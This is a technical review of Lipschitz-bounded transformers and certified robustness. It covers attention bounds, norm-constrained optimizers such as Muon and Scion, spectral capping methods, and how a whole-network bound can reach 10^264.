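LipShiFT certifies far more images than CertViT at a similar clean accuracy. But the convolutional network is clearly better on both measures, and even a small convolutional network with 2 million parameters reaches 77.4% clean and 60.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. These results give no reason to prefer a transformer if the goal is to certify images.

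Gupta and Verma claim that CertViT also beats earlier methods on convolutional networks, but they report much lower figures for those methods than Menon and colleagues do. For GloRo on CIFAR-10, with the same type of network, Gupta and Verma report a certified accuracy of 49.3%, while Menon and colleagues report 60.0%. CertViT's own figure is 57.3%, so its lead may come from weak baselines.

The LipShiFT certificates may overstate the model's robustness. Menon and colleagues multiply the model's bound at inference by one minus the rate of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and describe this as an empirical compensation. But dropout is normally off at inference, so the full network runs, and it isn't obvious that the smaller number is still an upper bound.

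A shift would also be a poor substitute for attention in a language model. Attention can draw on any earlier token and selects tokens by their content. If a 28-layer model could only shift information by one position per layer, no prediction could depend on a token more than 28 positions back.

### Bounds that do not grow with sequence length

To be useful for text, a bound has to stay small for long prompts, and most of the designs above don't achieve this. Castin and colleagues conclude from their measurements that it is difficult to constrain attention independently of sequence length. If the sequence length is fixed, as it usually is for images, they suggest dividing attention's output by their upper bound. For 197 tokens, a typical number for a vision transformer, with norm at most 1 and matrices V and A of spectral norm 1, the divisor is about 54. For the earlier example of 512 tokens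 of norm 30, it is about 70,000, which would leave attention with almost no effect.

Part of the growth occurs because every token can put its full weight on the same token. *Sinkhorn attention* prevents this by rescaling the matrix of weights until its columns sum to 1 as well as its rows, which limits the total weight that any one token receives. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) gives a bound for such attention heads that doesn't depend on sequence length. The bound is (1 + 2B · e^(4B)) times a combined norm of the value matrices, where B is a constant of the design. This factor grows quickly with B, from about 110 at B = 1 to about 12,000 at B = 2.

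The idea doesn't carry over directly to models that generate text. The first token in these models can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is 1. Its column has then reached the maximum sum of 1, so no later token can attend to it. The same argument applies to the second token and each one after it, so every token attends only to itself.

Other researchers have aimed for attention with a Lipschitz bound of exactly 1, so that the product of the layers' bounds stays at 1 at any depth. Xu, Li and colleagues did so in *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (2023). *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) lists their method among those that replace dot-product attention with a Lipschitz-controlled variant. It also describes an anonymous 2026 submission that derives a 1-Lipschitz attention layer from convex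 functions, and presents a similar design of its own.

### Attention as a gradient-descent step

Furuya and colleagues treat one token, x, as the query and the other tokens, y₁ to yₙ, as its context. Their attention layer computes

x − η · (w₁Ay₁ + … + wₙAyₙ)

where A is a weight matrix, η is a step size, and the weights w come from applying softmax to the products of x with each Ay. This differs from ordinary attention with a residual connection in two ways: the layer subtracts the weighted average instead of adding it, and the same matrix A supplies both the scores and the values.

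With these changes, the weighted average is the gradient of a convex function of x, the logarithm of the average of e^(x · Ay) over the context. The layer therefore takes one step of gradient descent on that function. If the step is short enough, gradient descent on a convex function never moves two points further apart. Furuya and colleagues show that the layer is 1-Lipschitz in x if η is at most 2 / max‖Ay‖², where the maximum is over all context tokens y the layer may receive.

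The variance that made ordinary attention so steep now reduces the layer's slope. For example, if the context is two numbers, 0 and 100, and A = 1, their variance at x = 0 is 2,500. With the largest allowed η, 0.0002, the slope there is 1 − 0.0002 · 2,500 = 0.5.

However, attention can't move the query very far. The weighted average has length at most max‖Ay‖, so the layer moves x by at most 2 / max‖Ay‖, which is 0.02 in this example. Scaling A down allows larger moves, but it also brings the scores closer together, so the layer becomes worse at picking out particular tokens. Furuya and colleagues don't test how much this matters in practice.

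Their MLP block is also a gradient step on a convex function. It computes x − τ · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), where τ is a step size unrelated to LipsFormer's τ, and it is 1-Lipschitz if τ is between 0 and 2/‖W‖². Stacking any number of these blocks keeps the bound at 1. The residual connection doesn't double the bound, because the limit on τ prevents the subtracted correction from moving two inputs further apart.

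This bound of 1 applies only when the query changes and the context stays the same. If the context changes, the network has a different finite bound, which depends on its depth and on the region that contains the tokens. Furuya and colleagues don't calculate it. They measure a change in context by the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that the tokens must move to turn one context into the other. Moving one token in a 1,000-token context by a distance of 1 counts as a change of at most 0.001. Because this distance is an average, their results don't depend on the number of tokens. Editing a word in a prompt usually changes the context of the token used for the prediction, so the less favourable bound for context changes applies.

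The main result is a *universal approximation theorem* for functions on a bounded region that output a single number and are 1-Lipschitz in the query and C-Lipschitz in the context, for any chosen C. For any such function and any error tolerance, some network built from these layers satisfies the same two Lipschitz bounds and stays within the tolerance on every input in the region.

The proof shows that the maximum and minimum of any two networks in the set are also in the set. It also shows that, for any two different inputs and any two values that differ by less than the maximum the Lipschitz bound allows, some network in the set takes those values at those inputs. By a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classic result about approximating functions, combining enough of these networks through maxima and minima can then approximate any target. For attention, the hard part was showing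 that the maximum of two networks stays in the set, because it takes two attention layers to run two others side by side.

The theorem resolves the concern that such a restrictive design might rule out some 1-Lipschitz functions altogether. It doesn't establish how large the network has to be or whether training would find the right weights, and Furuya and colleagues didn't train any networks. The networks in the theorem also begin and end with linear maps whose norms the construction doesn't limit. Furuya and colleagues consider only networks that meet the Lipschitz limits overall, so someone who trained such a model would still have to enforce them.

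They list further obstacles to practical use. The allowed step size in each layer depends on the largest ‖Ay‖ that can reach it, which is hard to estimate. The proof also covers only a single output number, while a language model produces one logit for every token in its vocabulary, and two vectors have no natural maximum that would let the same argument work. Finally, the theorem covers only targets that already have a small bound, and leaves open whether any such function predicts text well.

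## How can weight norms be kept under a limit throughout training?

The redesigned layers have a small Lipschitz bound only while their weight matrices have small norms, and training changes those matrices at every step. Several methods correct the weights after each step to keep every matrix's RMS-to-RMS norm at or below a *weight limit*, σ_max. Their success also depends on the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, because each correction has to undo any growth in the norms from the last update.

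### How much one update can add

The standard optimizer, AdamW, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η. This limits how far each entry moves, but it doesn't control the update's spectral norm, which is the most the update can stretch a vector. If every entry of a 1,024 × 256 matrix moves by +η, the update has a spectral norm of 512η, because all the entries push in the same direction. With random signs, it would be about 48η. You can't tell in advance which case an update will be closer to.

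Muon, an optimizer that Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, updates each weight matrix as a whole. It averages recent gradients into a matrix M, whose singular value decomposition is M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values and U and V contain the singular vectors. Muon replaces every singular value with 1 and moves the weights by η · UVᵀ. The update therefore has spectral norm η, whatever the gradients were. Computing the decomposition is slow on GPUs, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a polynomial that needs only matrix multiplications. For matrices that aren't square, Newhouse and colleagues rescale the update so that its RMS-to-RMS norm is η.

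Even if each update has norm at most η, the weights can grow by up to Tη over T updates. *Musec* (2026) reports that spectral norms reached 300 to 400 in a medium-sized language model trained with Muon. A preliminary report, *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026), offers an explanation. In a network where normalization cancels the scale of a weight matrix, gradients shrink as the weights grow, which slows plain gradient descent. Muon's updates don't shrink in this way because Muon ignores the size of the gradient.

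*Muown* (2026) traces the growth in spectral norm to the rows of the matrices. In a 500-million-parameter model, the spectral norm and the length of the longest row rose together, and freezing the row lengths at their starting values stopped the systematic growth. Freezing them is useful for stability but only loosely bounds the spectral norm, because a matrix with 1,024 rows of length 1 can have a spectral norm of up to 32.

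### Why weight decay settles at 1/λ

Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − λη at each step, where λ is the decay strength and η is the learning rate, so all the singular values shrink in the same proportion. With Muon, weight decay guarantees a limit on the weight norm, a guarantee it had not provided in decades of earlier use.

Suppose a matrix has norm w. Decay reduces the norm to w(1 − λη), and Muon's update then adds at most η. The two effects balance when

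w(1 − λη) + η = w

Subtracting w from both sides gives η = λη · w, so w = 1/λ. When the norm is above this value, decay removes more than an update can add, so the norm must fall. When the norm is below it, the norm can rise but never exceed it. A decay of 0.1 gives a limit of 10, and a decay of 1 gives a limit of 1. The learning rate η cancels, so changing it during training does not change the limit.

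Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, proved a bound that holds for any norm, including the RMS-to-RMS norm. If every update has norm at most b before it is multiplied by the learning rate η, and the weight decay λ satisfies ηλ ≤ 1, then any excess of the weights' norm over b/λ is multiplied by at most 1 − ηλ at each step. With η = 0.01, λ = 0.1 and b = 1, a matrix that starts above the limit of 10 loses at least half of its excess about every 700 steps.

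Chen and colleagues also tested this by training ResNet-18, a small image network, with λ = 2, which gives a limit of 0.5. Singular values that started above the limit fell below it within about 400 steps and stayed there. The limits also held for two larger image networks and for language models with 100 million and 300 million parameters, at λ = 2 and λ = 4.

They also proved the stronger result that Muon with weight decay in effect minimizes the training loss subject to a spectral norm of at most 1/λ. This result needs more assumptions, including a smooth loss, a learning rate that falls to zero on a suitable schedule, and vanishing gradient noise. Real training doesn't meet all of them, but the norm limit doesn't depend on them.

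AdamW gives no comparable guarantee. If its updates move each entry by at most η, the same argument limits each entry of the weights to 1/λ. But a 1,024 × 256 matrix whose entries all equal 1/λ has spectral norm 512/λ, so a decay of 0.1 would only guarantee a spectral norm of at most 5,120. Chen and colleagues compared the trained query, key and value matrices of a 500-million-parameter language model, and saw spectral regularization with Muon but no sign of it with AdamW.

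Even with Muon, weight decay is an imprecise way to limit weight norms. A network with three weight matrices and λ = 0.1 has a guaranteed Lipschitz bound of 10³, or 1,000. Increasing λ lowers this bound, but it also shrinks all the small singular values, which don't affect the bound.

### Building the limit into the optimizer

In *Training Deep Learning Models with Norm-Constrained LMOs* (2025), Pethick, Xie and colleagues noted the connection between weight decay and a norm limit, and presented Scion, an optimizer that makes the limit part of the update. Newhouse and colleagues later used the same connection.

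Scion starts from a *linear minimization oracle*, or LMO. Among all matrices with norm at most ρ, the LMO picks the one that would reduce the loss fastest according to the averaged gradient. For the spectral norm, the answer is −ρ · UVᵀ, which is Muon's direction multiplied by ρ. Scion then moves the weights W part of the way toward this matrix:

W ← (1 − γ) · W + γ · LMO

where γ is a step size between 0 and 1. Both matrices on the right have norm at most ρ, and a weighted average of two such matrices also has norm at most ρ. So if the weights start within the limit, they can't leave it, and no correction is necessary afterwards.

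Pethick and colleagues also tested an unconstrained version, which adds γ · LMO without shrinking W. If W starts at zero, its norm can reach ρ times the sum of the step sizes, so 5,000 steps of 0.01 could produce a norm of 50ρ. Adding weight decay μ restores a limit of ρ/μ. Muon with weight decay is the case ρ = 1 and μ = λ, which gives 1/λ again. *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* (2026) derives a similar link for optimizers that clip the singular values of each update instead of setting them all to 1, and recovers Muon as a limiting case.

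The constraint raised validation loss only slightly in the largest test. Pethick and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model, which reached a validation loss (lower is better) of 2.890 with Scion and 2.882 with the unconstrained version. Muon reached 2.909 and Adam 3.024. However, they took the settings from a 124-million-parameter model, and they found that the best learning rate for Adam and Muon changes with model width, so the comparison with those two may favor Scion.

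The 3-billion-parameter model is also not a Lipschitz network. It normalizes its activations with RMSNorm, which cancels much of the effect of weight size and probably makes the limit less restrictive. For language models whose first and last layers share weights, Pethick and colleagues recommend limiting the largest entry of those layers instead of the spectral norm. Their result is good evidence that a norm limit is compatible with fast training, but not that a transformer with a small Lipschitz bound can predict text well.

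### Changing the singular values directly

The other approach is to let the optimizer take its step and then adjust the matrix to limit its norm. Suppose the limit is 1 and a Muon step of 0.01 has left a matrix with singular values 1.01, 1.01, 0.5 and 0.1. The table shows how one application of each method that Newhouse and colleagues tested would change these values, using λ = 1 for weight decay and λ = 0.05 for spectral weight decay.

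| Method | Singular values afterwards | Does it guarantee the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1.00, 1.00, 0.495, 0.099 | Yes, with Muon, at 1/λ |
| Spectral weight decay | 0.96, 1.01, 0.5, 0.1 | No |
| Spectral normalization | 1, 1, 0.495, 0.099 | Yes, if it measures the norm exactly |
| Projection toward orthogonal matrices | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Yes, once the projection converges |
| Spectral hammer | 1, 1.01, 0.5, 0.1 | No |
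| Spectral soft cap | 1, 1, 0.4997, 0.1 | Yes, with Muon |
| Spectral hard cap | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.1 | Yes, up to approximation error |

*Spectral weight decay* shrinks only a weight matrix's largest singular value, σ₁, by a fixed proportion λ. It subtracts λσ₁u₁v₁ᵀ from the matrix, where u₁ and v₁ are the corresponding left and right singular vectors. This discourages large norms but does not enforce a fixed limit.

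*Spectral normalization* divides the matrix by its largest singular value, σ₁, and multiplies it by the limit. Its main advantage is that it works whatever the optimizer did. But it scales down every singular value to fix the largest one. In the extreme case where the limit is 1 and every step adds 0.01 to the largest singular value and nothing to one that starts at 0.5, the smaller one would fall to about 0.00002 after 1,000 steps.

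*Projection toward orthogonal matrices* (Newhouse and colleagues call it Stiefel manifold projection) pushes every singular value to the same value, including the small ones. Cisse and colleagues did this in 2017 with the polynomial (1 + β)x − βx³, which leaves 1 unchanged and moves nearby values toward it. Newhouse and colleagues used a polynomial that converges faster. Miyato and colleagues raised the usual objection, that the singular values can no longer show which directions matter more. Thinking Machines' *Modular Manifolds* describes a version of Muon that keeps the weights orthogonal as part of the optimization itself.

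*Spectral hammer*, introduced by Newhouse and colleagues, sets the largest singular value to the limit at each step and leaves the others unchanged, so it fails when several cross the limit together. This is likely with Muon because each update has many equally strong directions. If 100 singular values sit at the limit and one update raises them all, spectral hammer corrects one and leaves 99 above the limit. It suits AdamW better because AdamW's updates tend to concentrate on a few directions, but it still doesn't guarantee that the norm stays under the limit.

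### Working through the soft cap

An ideal correction would reduce every singular value above the limit to the limit and leave the rest unchanged. As *MuCon* (2026) points out, this clipping gives the closest matrix within the limit, measured by the squared differences between entries. Exact clipping requires a singular value decomposition, which is too slow to run on every matrix at every step.

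Newhouse and colleagues avoid computing the singular value decomposition by using *odd polynomials*, which contain only odd powers. If W = UΣVᵀ, then W · Wᵀ · W = UΣ³Vᵀ, because the inner U and V factors cancel. Two matrix multiplications therefore cube every singular value without computing any of them. Similarly, applying any odd polynomial to W applies it to each singular value. Weight decay is the simplest example, with the polynomial (1 − λη)x.

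The *spectral soft cap* applies two such polynomials in turn:

p₁(x) = x − αx³

p₂(x) = x + αx³

where α is a small positive number that sets the strength. The first polynomial shrinks large values and the second adds most of the loss back. Expanding the combination shows why small values barely change:

p₂(p₁(x)) = x − 3α²x⁵ + 3α³x⁷ − α⁴x⁹

The x³ terms cancel, so the main effect is a reduction of 3α²x⁵. A singular value half as large therefore shrinks by about 1/32 as much, compared with half as much under weight decay.

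The remaining task is to choose α so that the cap removes exactly what Muon can add. If the norm is at the limit σ_max before the step, then after decay and the update it is at most

k = σ_max · (1 − λη) + η

The cap has to bring k back to σ_max, so we need p₂(p₁(k)) = σ_max. Written out, this is a quartic equation in α:

−k⁹α⁴ + 3k⁷α³ − 3k⁵α² + k − σ_max = 0

Newhouse and colleagues set α to the smallest positive solution. Their Theorem 3.1 then guarantees that a matrix that starts within the limit is still within it after Muon's update and the cap. They give no such guarantee for AdamW because nobody knows how large k could be.

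For a limit of 1, a step of 0.01 and no decay, k is 1.01 and α is about 0.058. The first polynomial maps a singular value of 1.01 to about 0.950, and the second maps 0.950 to 1.000. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.4997, and one of 0.1 changes by only 0.0000001. If the cap were applied 1,000 times with no updates in between, 0.5 would fall only to about 0.37, and 0.1 would still be almost exactly 0.1.

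The learning rate usually falls to zero by the end of training, and α has to fall with it. For a step of 0.0001, α is about 0.0058. If α stayed at 0.058, the cap would keep removing 0.01 from the largest singular values while the updates added almost nothing, and the norm would drop well below the limit.

The calculation assumes the worst case, where each update pushes the matrix exactly along its largest direction. Real updates often don't, especially near the end of training, so the cap can be slightly stronger than necessary and the norm may shrink a little.

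### The hard cap and clipped weight decay

The *spectral hard cap* is a closer approximation to clipping. It relies on the identity

min(x, σ_max) = ½ · (σ_max + x − |σ_max − x|)

The hard cap replaces each singular value x with ½ · (σ_max + x − |σ_max − x|), where σ_max is the limit. For a limit of 1, this turns 1.2 into ½ · (1 + 1.2 − 0.2) = 1 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. The absolute value is the difficult part to compute, but it equals (σ_max − x) times the sign of (σ_max − x), and Muon already has a fast routine for the matrix version of the sign function. Newhouse and colleagues build the hard cap from two calls to this routine, following work by Cesista and by Su.

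The hard-cap routine is approximate, and its error does not shrink with the learning rate. Late in training, the error at each step can be larger than the update, and these errors build up. Newhouse and colleagues therefore prove their theorem for the soft cap, even though the hard cap is closer to the ideal.

They also describe a gentler variant, spectrally clipped weight decay, which decays only the part of each singular value above a threshold β. With Muon, the norm settles at β + η · (1 − λ)/λ, where λ is now the fraction of the excess removed at each step. For β = 1, λ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the norm settles at 1.09. As η falls to zero, this value approaches β, so the final guarantee can be tight without strong decay. Their sweeps don't include this variant.

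### Which methods worked best in training

Newhouse and colleagues compared the methods in about 2,400 short training runs, around 1,600 with small MLPs on CIFAR-10 and 800 with small transformers on Shakespeare's text.

The MLPs had three layers of weights, a width of 256 and ReLU activations. Newhouse and colleagues trained each one for 50 passes through the data, with a learning rate that fell steadily to zero. They tested all seven correction methods with Muon and five with AdamW, leaving out the caps, which were designed for Muon. For each correction strength or weight limit, they tried 16 learning rates. The weight limits ran from 2 to 8 for AdamW and mostly from 4 to 10 for Muon. Each network's Lipschitz bound is the product of the RMS-to-RMS norms of its weight matrices.

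The transformers had about 2 million parameters, three layers and a context of 256 characters, and trained for 2,000 steps. Newhouse and colleagues tested only weight decay, spectral normalization and one other method per optimizer (the hammer for AdamW and the soft cap for Muon) on them. The weight norm limits ranged from 1 to 3.

Muon reached a lower validation loss than AdamW on both tasks, with a smaller Lipschitz bound. Spectral normalization guarantees the limit with any optimizer, so Muon's bounded updates can't fully explain the improvement. Muon may just be better at training under a tight limit. With AdamW, only the hammer was competitive, and it doesn't enforce a bound.

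Among the Muon runs on CIFAR-10 that reached a low loss, the lowest loss at a given Lipschitz bound came from spectral normalization, the soft cap or the hard cap. Only these three methods came within 1% of the accuracy of the baseline, Muon with ordinary weight decay. The others came within 4%. The best runs used limits of 6 for spectral normalization and the soft cap, and 5 for the hard cap. Because the network has three weight matrices, these limits guarantee Lipschitz bounds of at most 216 and 125, compared with 1,000 for the baseline's decay of 0.1.

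Newhouse and colleagues also tracked the norm of the hidden weight matrix in the best run for each method. Spectral normalization and orthogonal projection held it exactly at the target, while weight decay and the two caps kept it below. Spectral hammer let the norm exceed the target and didn't control it reliably within 50 epochs, which fits the explanation that Muon raises many singular values at once and the hammer can only correct one. The norm began to converge toward the target near the end, as the learning rate fell, so spectral hammer might do better in longer runs.

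The ranking of the best methods is less certain than the difference between Muon and AdamW. Newhouse and colleagues plot only the lowest validation loss in each range of bounds, which favors methods that got lucky in one of many settings, and they used a single random seed for the MLPs. So I would not read much into a small gap between the soft cap and spectral normalization.

To reach the losses they report on Shakespeare, Newhouse and colleagues also had to set each residual layer's learning rate to half that of the next layer. They don't know why this was necessary. They then applied the three frontier methods to a language model with 145 million parameters, about 70 times larger than the Shakespeare models.

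### When the limit is not quite a limit

Spectral normalization has to estimate a weight matrix's largest singular value at every step. In the larger runs, Newhouse and colleagues did this with *power iteration*, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction of greatest stretch. They used only two iterations to save time, and the weight norms exceeded the specified limit by around 10%.

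Power iteration can leave the norm above the limit because it measures how much the matrix stretches one particular vector. That stretch can't be more than the true maximum, and it is less if the vector hasn't yet lined up with the direction the matrix stretches most. Dividing by an estimate that is 9% too low leaves a norm 10% too high.

Such errors compound. If a network multiplied 48 matrices together and each was 10% over its limit, the bound would be about 97 times larger than the product of the limits. The effect in a transformer depends on how its residual connections combine the blocks, but a bound calculated from σ_max would still be too small to be a guarantee.

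A bound calculated from accurately measured norms doesn't have this problem. Newhouse and colleagues appear to calculate bounds from the trained weights, at least for the MLPs. One network with a limit of 3 has a reported bound of 15.2, whereas the limits alone would give 3³ = 27. The overshoot still weakens their claim to enforce a bound chosen before training, because the weights can end up with a larger one. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) released figure data and model checkpoints with *Lipschitz Bounded Neural Networks*, so others can measure the norms of the released weights.

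Muon's update can also be larger than intended. The polynomial used in the 145-million-parameter runs can inflate a singular value of the update to 1.145 instead of 1. Newhouse and colleagues allow for this by setting the soft cap to handle steps of up to 1.145 · 1.05 · η, where the 1.05 is a margin for rounding errors. If the soft cap from the earlier example were set for steps of 0.01 but the steps were 0.012, the norm could settle about 4% above the limit. Larger updates also raise the limit under weight decay. With λ = 0.1, updates of 1.145η raise it from 10 to 11.45.

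A certificate depends only on the final weights, so the limit can be enforced once, after training. An exact singular value decomposition is too slow to repeat at every training step, but running it once on each finished matrix is practical. Dividing each matrix that exceeds the limit by the ratio of its norm to the limit would then restore the limit. Accuracy would have to be checked again afterwards, since changing many matrices by 10% might reduce it.

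## How is a bound for a whole transformer computed, and why can it reach 10^264?

Newhouse and colleagues calculate a bound for a whole transformer from the norms of its weight matrices. They first find a limit on the size of the token vectors at each layer, then use those limits to bound each block. When no weight matrix has a norm above 1, the vectors can't grow and the bound stays small. With a norm limit of 16, the possible size of the vectors grows at every layer. Attention's bound rises with the square of that size, so the bound for a model with 12 layers reaches 10²⁶⁴.

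### Residual connections that take an average

The method relies on two changes to the architecture from Large, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*. They wanted a learning rate that works at any width and depth, rather than certificates. They assign each part of a network a *sensitivity*, which estimates that part's Lipschitz bound with respect to its input, and recommend designing every block to have sensitivity 1.

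The first change replaces x + block(x) with a weighted average:

((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x)

where N is the number of residual connections. If the block has bound K, the connection has bound 1 + (K − 1)/N. For K = 1, this is exactly 1, so the whole stack has bound 1 at any depth. For K = 2 and N = 24, the stack has bound (25/24)²⁴, or about 2.7, whereas 24 ordinary residual connections around the same blocks would give 3²⁴, about 280 billion.

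LipsFormer's weighted residual connections also start with a weight of 1/N on the block, but they keep all of x, so with K = 1 the bound is 2.7 instead of 1. Averaging keeps the bound at 1 but weakens the original signal. After 24 connections, only (23/24)²⁴, or 36%, of the embedding comes through unchanged, and the blocks have to supply the rest.

### Dividing the attention scores by d

The second change is to the scores inside softmax. Standard attention divides the product of a query and a key by √d, where d is the length of a query vector. "Attention Is All You Need", the original transformer paper, uses √d because two random vectors whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1 have a dot product with variance d.

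Trained queries and keys aren't random, though. If a query and a key are identical and have RMS norm 1, their dot product equals their dimension d. Standard attention divides this by √d, so the score is 11.3 for d = 128 and grows with d. Large and colleagues divide by d instead, so the score is 1 for any d.

Large and colleagues prove that attention with this scaling is 1-Lipschitz as long as every query, key and value has RMS norm at most 1. They measure the input change as the sum of the changes in the queries, keys and values, each in the max-over-tokens RMS norm. All three come from the same token vectors, so moving the vectors by 0.1 can move the sum by 0.3. Large and colleagues therefore multiply attention's output by 1/3 to give the whole block a sensitivity of 1.

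This scaling makes it hard for attention to focus. Every score lies between −1 and 1, so one token can get at most e² (about 7.4) times the weight of another. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, one token can receive at most about 0.7% of the total weight. Newhouse and colleagues therefore treat the scale of the attention scores as a setting to tune. Raising the largest possible score from 1 to 10 makes the weights up to 10 times as sensitive to changes in the queries and keys.

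### Why the guarantee needs unit norms

Large and colleagues' depth-independent bound requires every weight matrix to have an RMS-to-RMS norm of at most 1 and every query, key and value to have an RMS norm of at most 1. They initialize the weights to satisfy this but don't enforce it during training, which they list as a limitation.

Large and colleagues' language model also applies layer normalization before every block to keep the vectors at a standard size, even though layer normalization's slope can be unlimited. They describe it as satisfying their condition only approximately, for inputs with RMS norm near 1. Their MLP blocks use GELU multiplied by √2, which has a sensitivity of about 1 for typical vectors with a balance of positive and negative entries, but a maximum slope of about 1.6. Their result is therefore a good rule for designing networks that train well, but it doesn't certify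 a Lipschitz bound for a trained transformer.

Newhouse and colleagues made the bound rigorous by removing layer normalization, dividing GELU by its steepest slope, 1.1289, limiting the embeddings to RMS norm 1 and constraining the weights after every training step. However, they couldn't get high accuracy with a weight limit of 1. With a higher limit, the token vectors can exceed RMS norm 1, and there is no layer normalization to rescale them, so they needed a bound on attention that holds for larger inputs.

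### The attention theorem

Let ‖q‖, ‖k‖ and ‖v‖ be the max-over-tokens RMS norms of the queries, keys and values. Newhouse and colleagues prove that attention with 1/d scaling has the bound

max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖))

when you measure the input change by adding the changes in q, k and v. If all three norms are at most 1, this is 1, which is the earlier result. If all three are 10, it is 100. There is no conflict with the proof by Kim and colleagues that dot-product attention has no global bound, since the bound here grows without limit as the inputs grow.

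The proof splits the change in the output into two parts:

1. **The values change and the weights stay fixed.** Each output is a weighted average of values, so it moves by at most the largest change in any value, ‖Δv‖.
2. **The weights change and the values stay fixed.** If a query changes, the weight on each key changes in proportion to how far that key lies from the weighted average of all the keys. The weighted average of these distances is at most the size of the largest key. The absolute changes in one token's weights therefore add up to at most ‖k‖ · ‖Δq‖. By a similar argument, a change in the keys adds at most ‖q‖ · ‖Δk‖. The output then moves by at most ‖v‖ times the total.

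Adding the two parts gives

‖Δv‖ + ‖v‖ · ‖k‖ · ‖Δq‖ + ‖v‖ · ‖q‖ · ‖Δk‖

and the theorem takes the largest of the three coefficients. The 1/d scaling matters in the second part, where it turns the dot product of two vectors into at most the product of their RMS norms. With 1/√d, an extra factor of √d would remain.

The bound doesn't depend on the prompt length n, because each token's attention weights sum to 1 and the norm depends only on the largest token vector. This is an advantage over the bounds of Castin and colleagues, which grow at least as fast as √n at practical lengths.

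The bound still grows with input size. In the earlier two-token example with t = 10, the slope was 25.5. For tokens of size up to 10, the theorem gives a bound of 100 for attention, or 300 once you count the token's three roles as query, key and value.

### The calculation, step by step

Let α be 1/N, the weight on each block. The calculation runs through the network twice.

The first pass finds the largest possible RMS norm of a token vector at each point, starting from 1 at the embeddings. Attention takes weighted averages of the values, so its output is at most ‖W_V‖ · ‖W_out‖ / 3 times the size of its input, where W_V and W_out are the value and output matrices. An MLP block's output is at most ‖W_in‖ · ‖W_out‖ / 1.1289 times the size of its input, because GELU never increases the absolute value of a number. If a block multiplies size by g, the residual connection multiplies it by

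(1 − α) + α · g

The second pass computes the Lipschitz bound. At each residual connection, it multiplies the running bound by

(1 − α) + α · L_block

where L_block is the block's own bound. For an MLP block, Newhouse and colleagues use the product of its two weight norms divided by 1.1289. For attention, it is

(1/3) · ‖W_out‖ · (‖W_Q‖ + ‖W_K‖ + ‖W_V‖) · max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖))

The first pass bounds the norms of q, k and v, since each is at most the size of the token vectors times the norm of the matrix that produces it. The last step multiplies the bound by the norm of the output matrix and by the *final logit scale*, a fixed number that multiplies the logits.

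The method takes very little compute because it needs only one norm per matrix. Its bound is tighter than the one in LipsFormer's theorem because it uses each weight norm separately, while LipsFormer's theorem uses the largest block bound for every block.

### A weight limit of 1

Newhouse and colleagues report a bound of 10 for their 145-million-parameter model with a weight limit of 1 and a final logit scale of 8. They publish only the total, but you can reconstruct the calculation from the formulas by assuming that every matrix is exactly at its limit.

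In the first pass, an attention connection multiplies the size of the vectors by at most 23/24 + 1/72, or about 0.97, and an MLP connection by at most about 0.995. The vectors can only shrink, so the attention theorem gives a bound of 1 at every layer. Each of the 24 residual connections then has a bound of 1, and so does the whole stack. Multiplying by the output matrix's norm of 1 and the logit scale of 8 gives a bound of 8 for the whole transformer.

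The rest of the reported 10 may come from spectral normalization, which Newhouse and colleagues used for this model and which can overshoot by 10%. If every matrix had a norm of 1.1, the formulas would give about 10.4. Either way, most of the bound comes from the logit scale.

### A weight limit of 16

With a limit of 16, an attention connection multiplies the possible size of the vectors by

23/24 + 16² / (3 · 24) ≈ 4.5

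and an MLP connection multiplies it by

23/24 + 16² / (1.1289 · 24) ≈ 10.4

Each layer multiplies the bound on the size of the token vectors by about 47. If those vectors have size A, the queries, keys and values can have size 16A, so the theorem gives a bound of 256A². The four weight matrices contribute another factor of 256, which makes the bound for an attention block 65,536 · A². The table shows this reconstruction for 12 layers, with every matrix at its limit.

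| Layer | Largest token size before attention | Factor from attention | Factor from MLP | Bound so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,700 | 10.4 | 28,000 |
| 2 | 47 | 6 million | 10.4 | 1.8 × 10¹² |
| 3 | 2,200 | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 10.4 | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| 12 | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁴⁰ | 10.4 | 1.4 × 10²⁷⁴ |

The output matrix multiplies the bound by 16, bringing it to about 10²⁷⁵. A final logit scale of 8 would add almost 1 to the exponent.

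About 220 of the 275 orders of magnitude come from growth in the size of the vectors. If every token stayed at RMS norm 1 and the weights still had norm 16, the same formulas would give a bound of about 10⁵⁵, still too large to be a useful guarantee. Growth adds so much because attention squares the size of its input, and later layers receive the growth from all the earlier ones. The exponent therefore rises roughly with the square of the depth. Doubling the model to 24 layers, with each block's weight halved to match, would give about 10⁷⁵⁵.

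### Comparing the reconstruction with the published bounds

The published 10²⁶⁴ comes from Newhouse and colleagues' calculation for their trained model. The reconstruction is about 11 orders of magnitude higher, which is a small gap here because the bound changes roughly as the 500th power of the weight norms. If every norm were 15.2 instead of the limit of 16, the formulas would give 10²⁶⁴. If every norm were 17.6, which is 10% over the limit, they would give 10²⁹⁷. A 5% difference in the norms is therefore enough to explain the gap, though this doesn't prove that the trained norms were about 15.2.

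For the models with a limit of 8, the reconstruction gives a bound of 10¹³⁸. Newhouse and colleagues report 10¹³⁴ with spectral normalization, 10¹¹⁰ with the soft cap and 10¹⁰⁵ with the hard cap. The two caps may have smaller bounds because they left many matrices below the limit.

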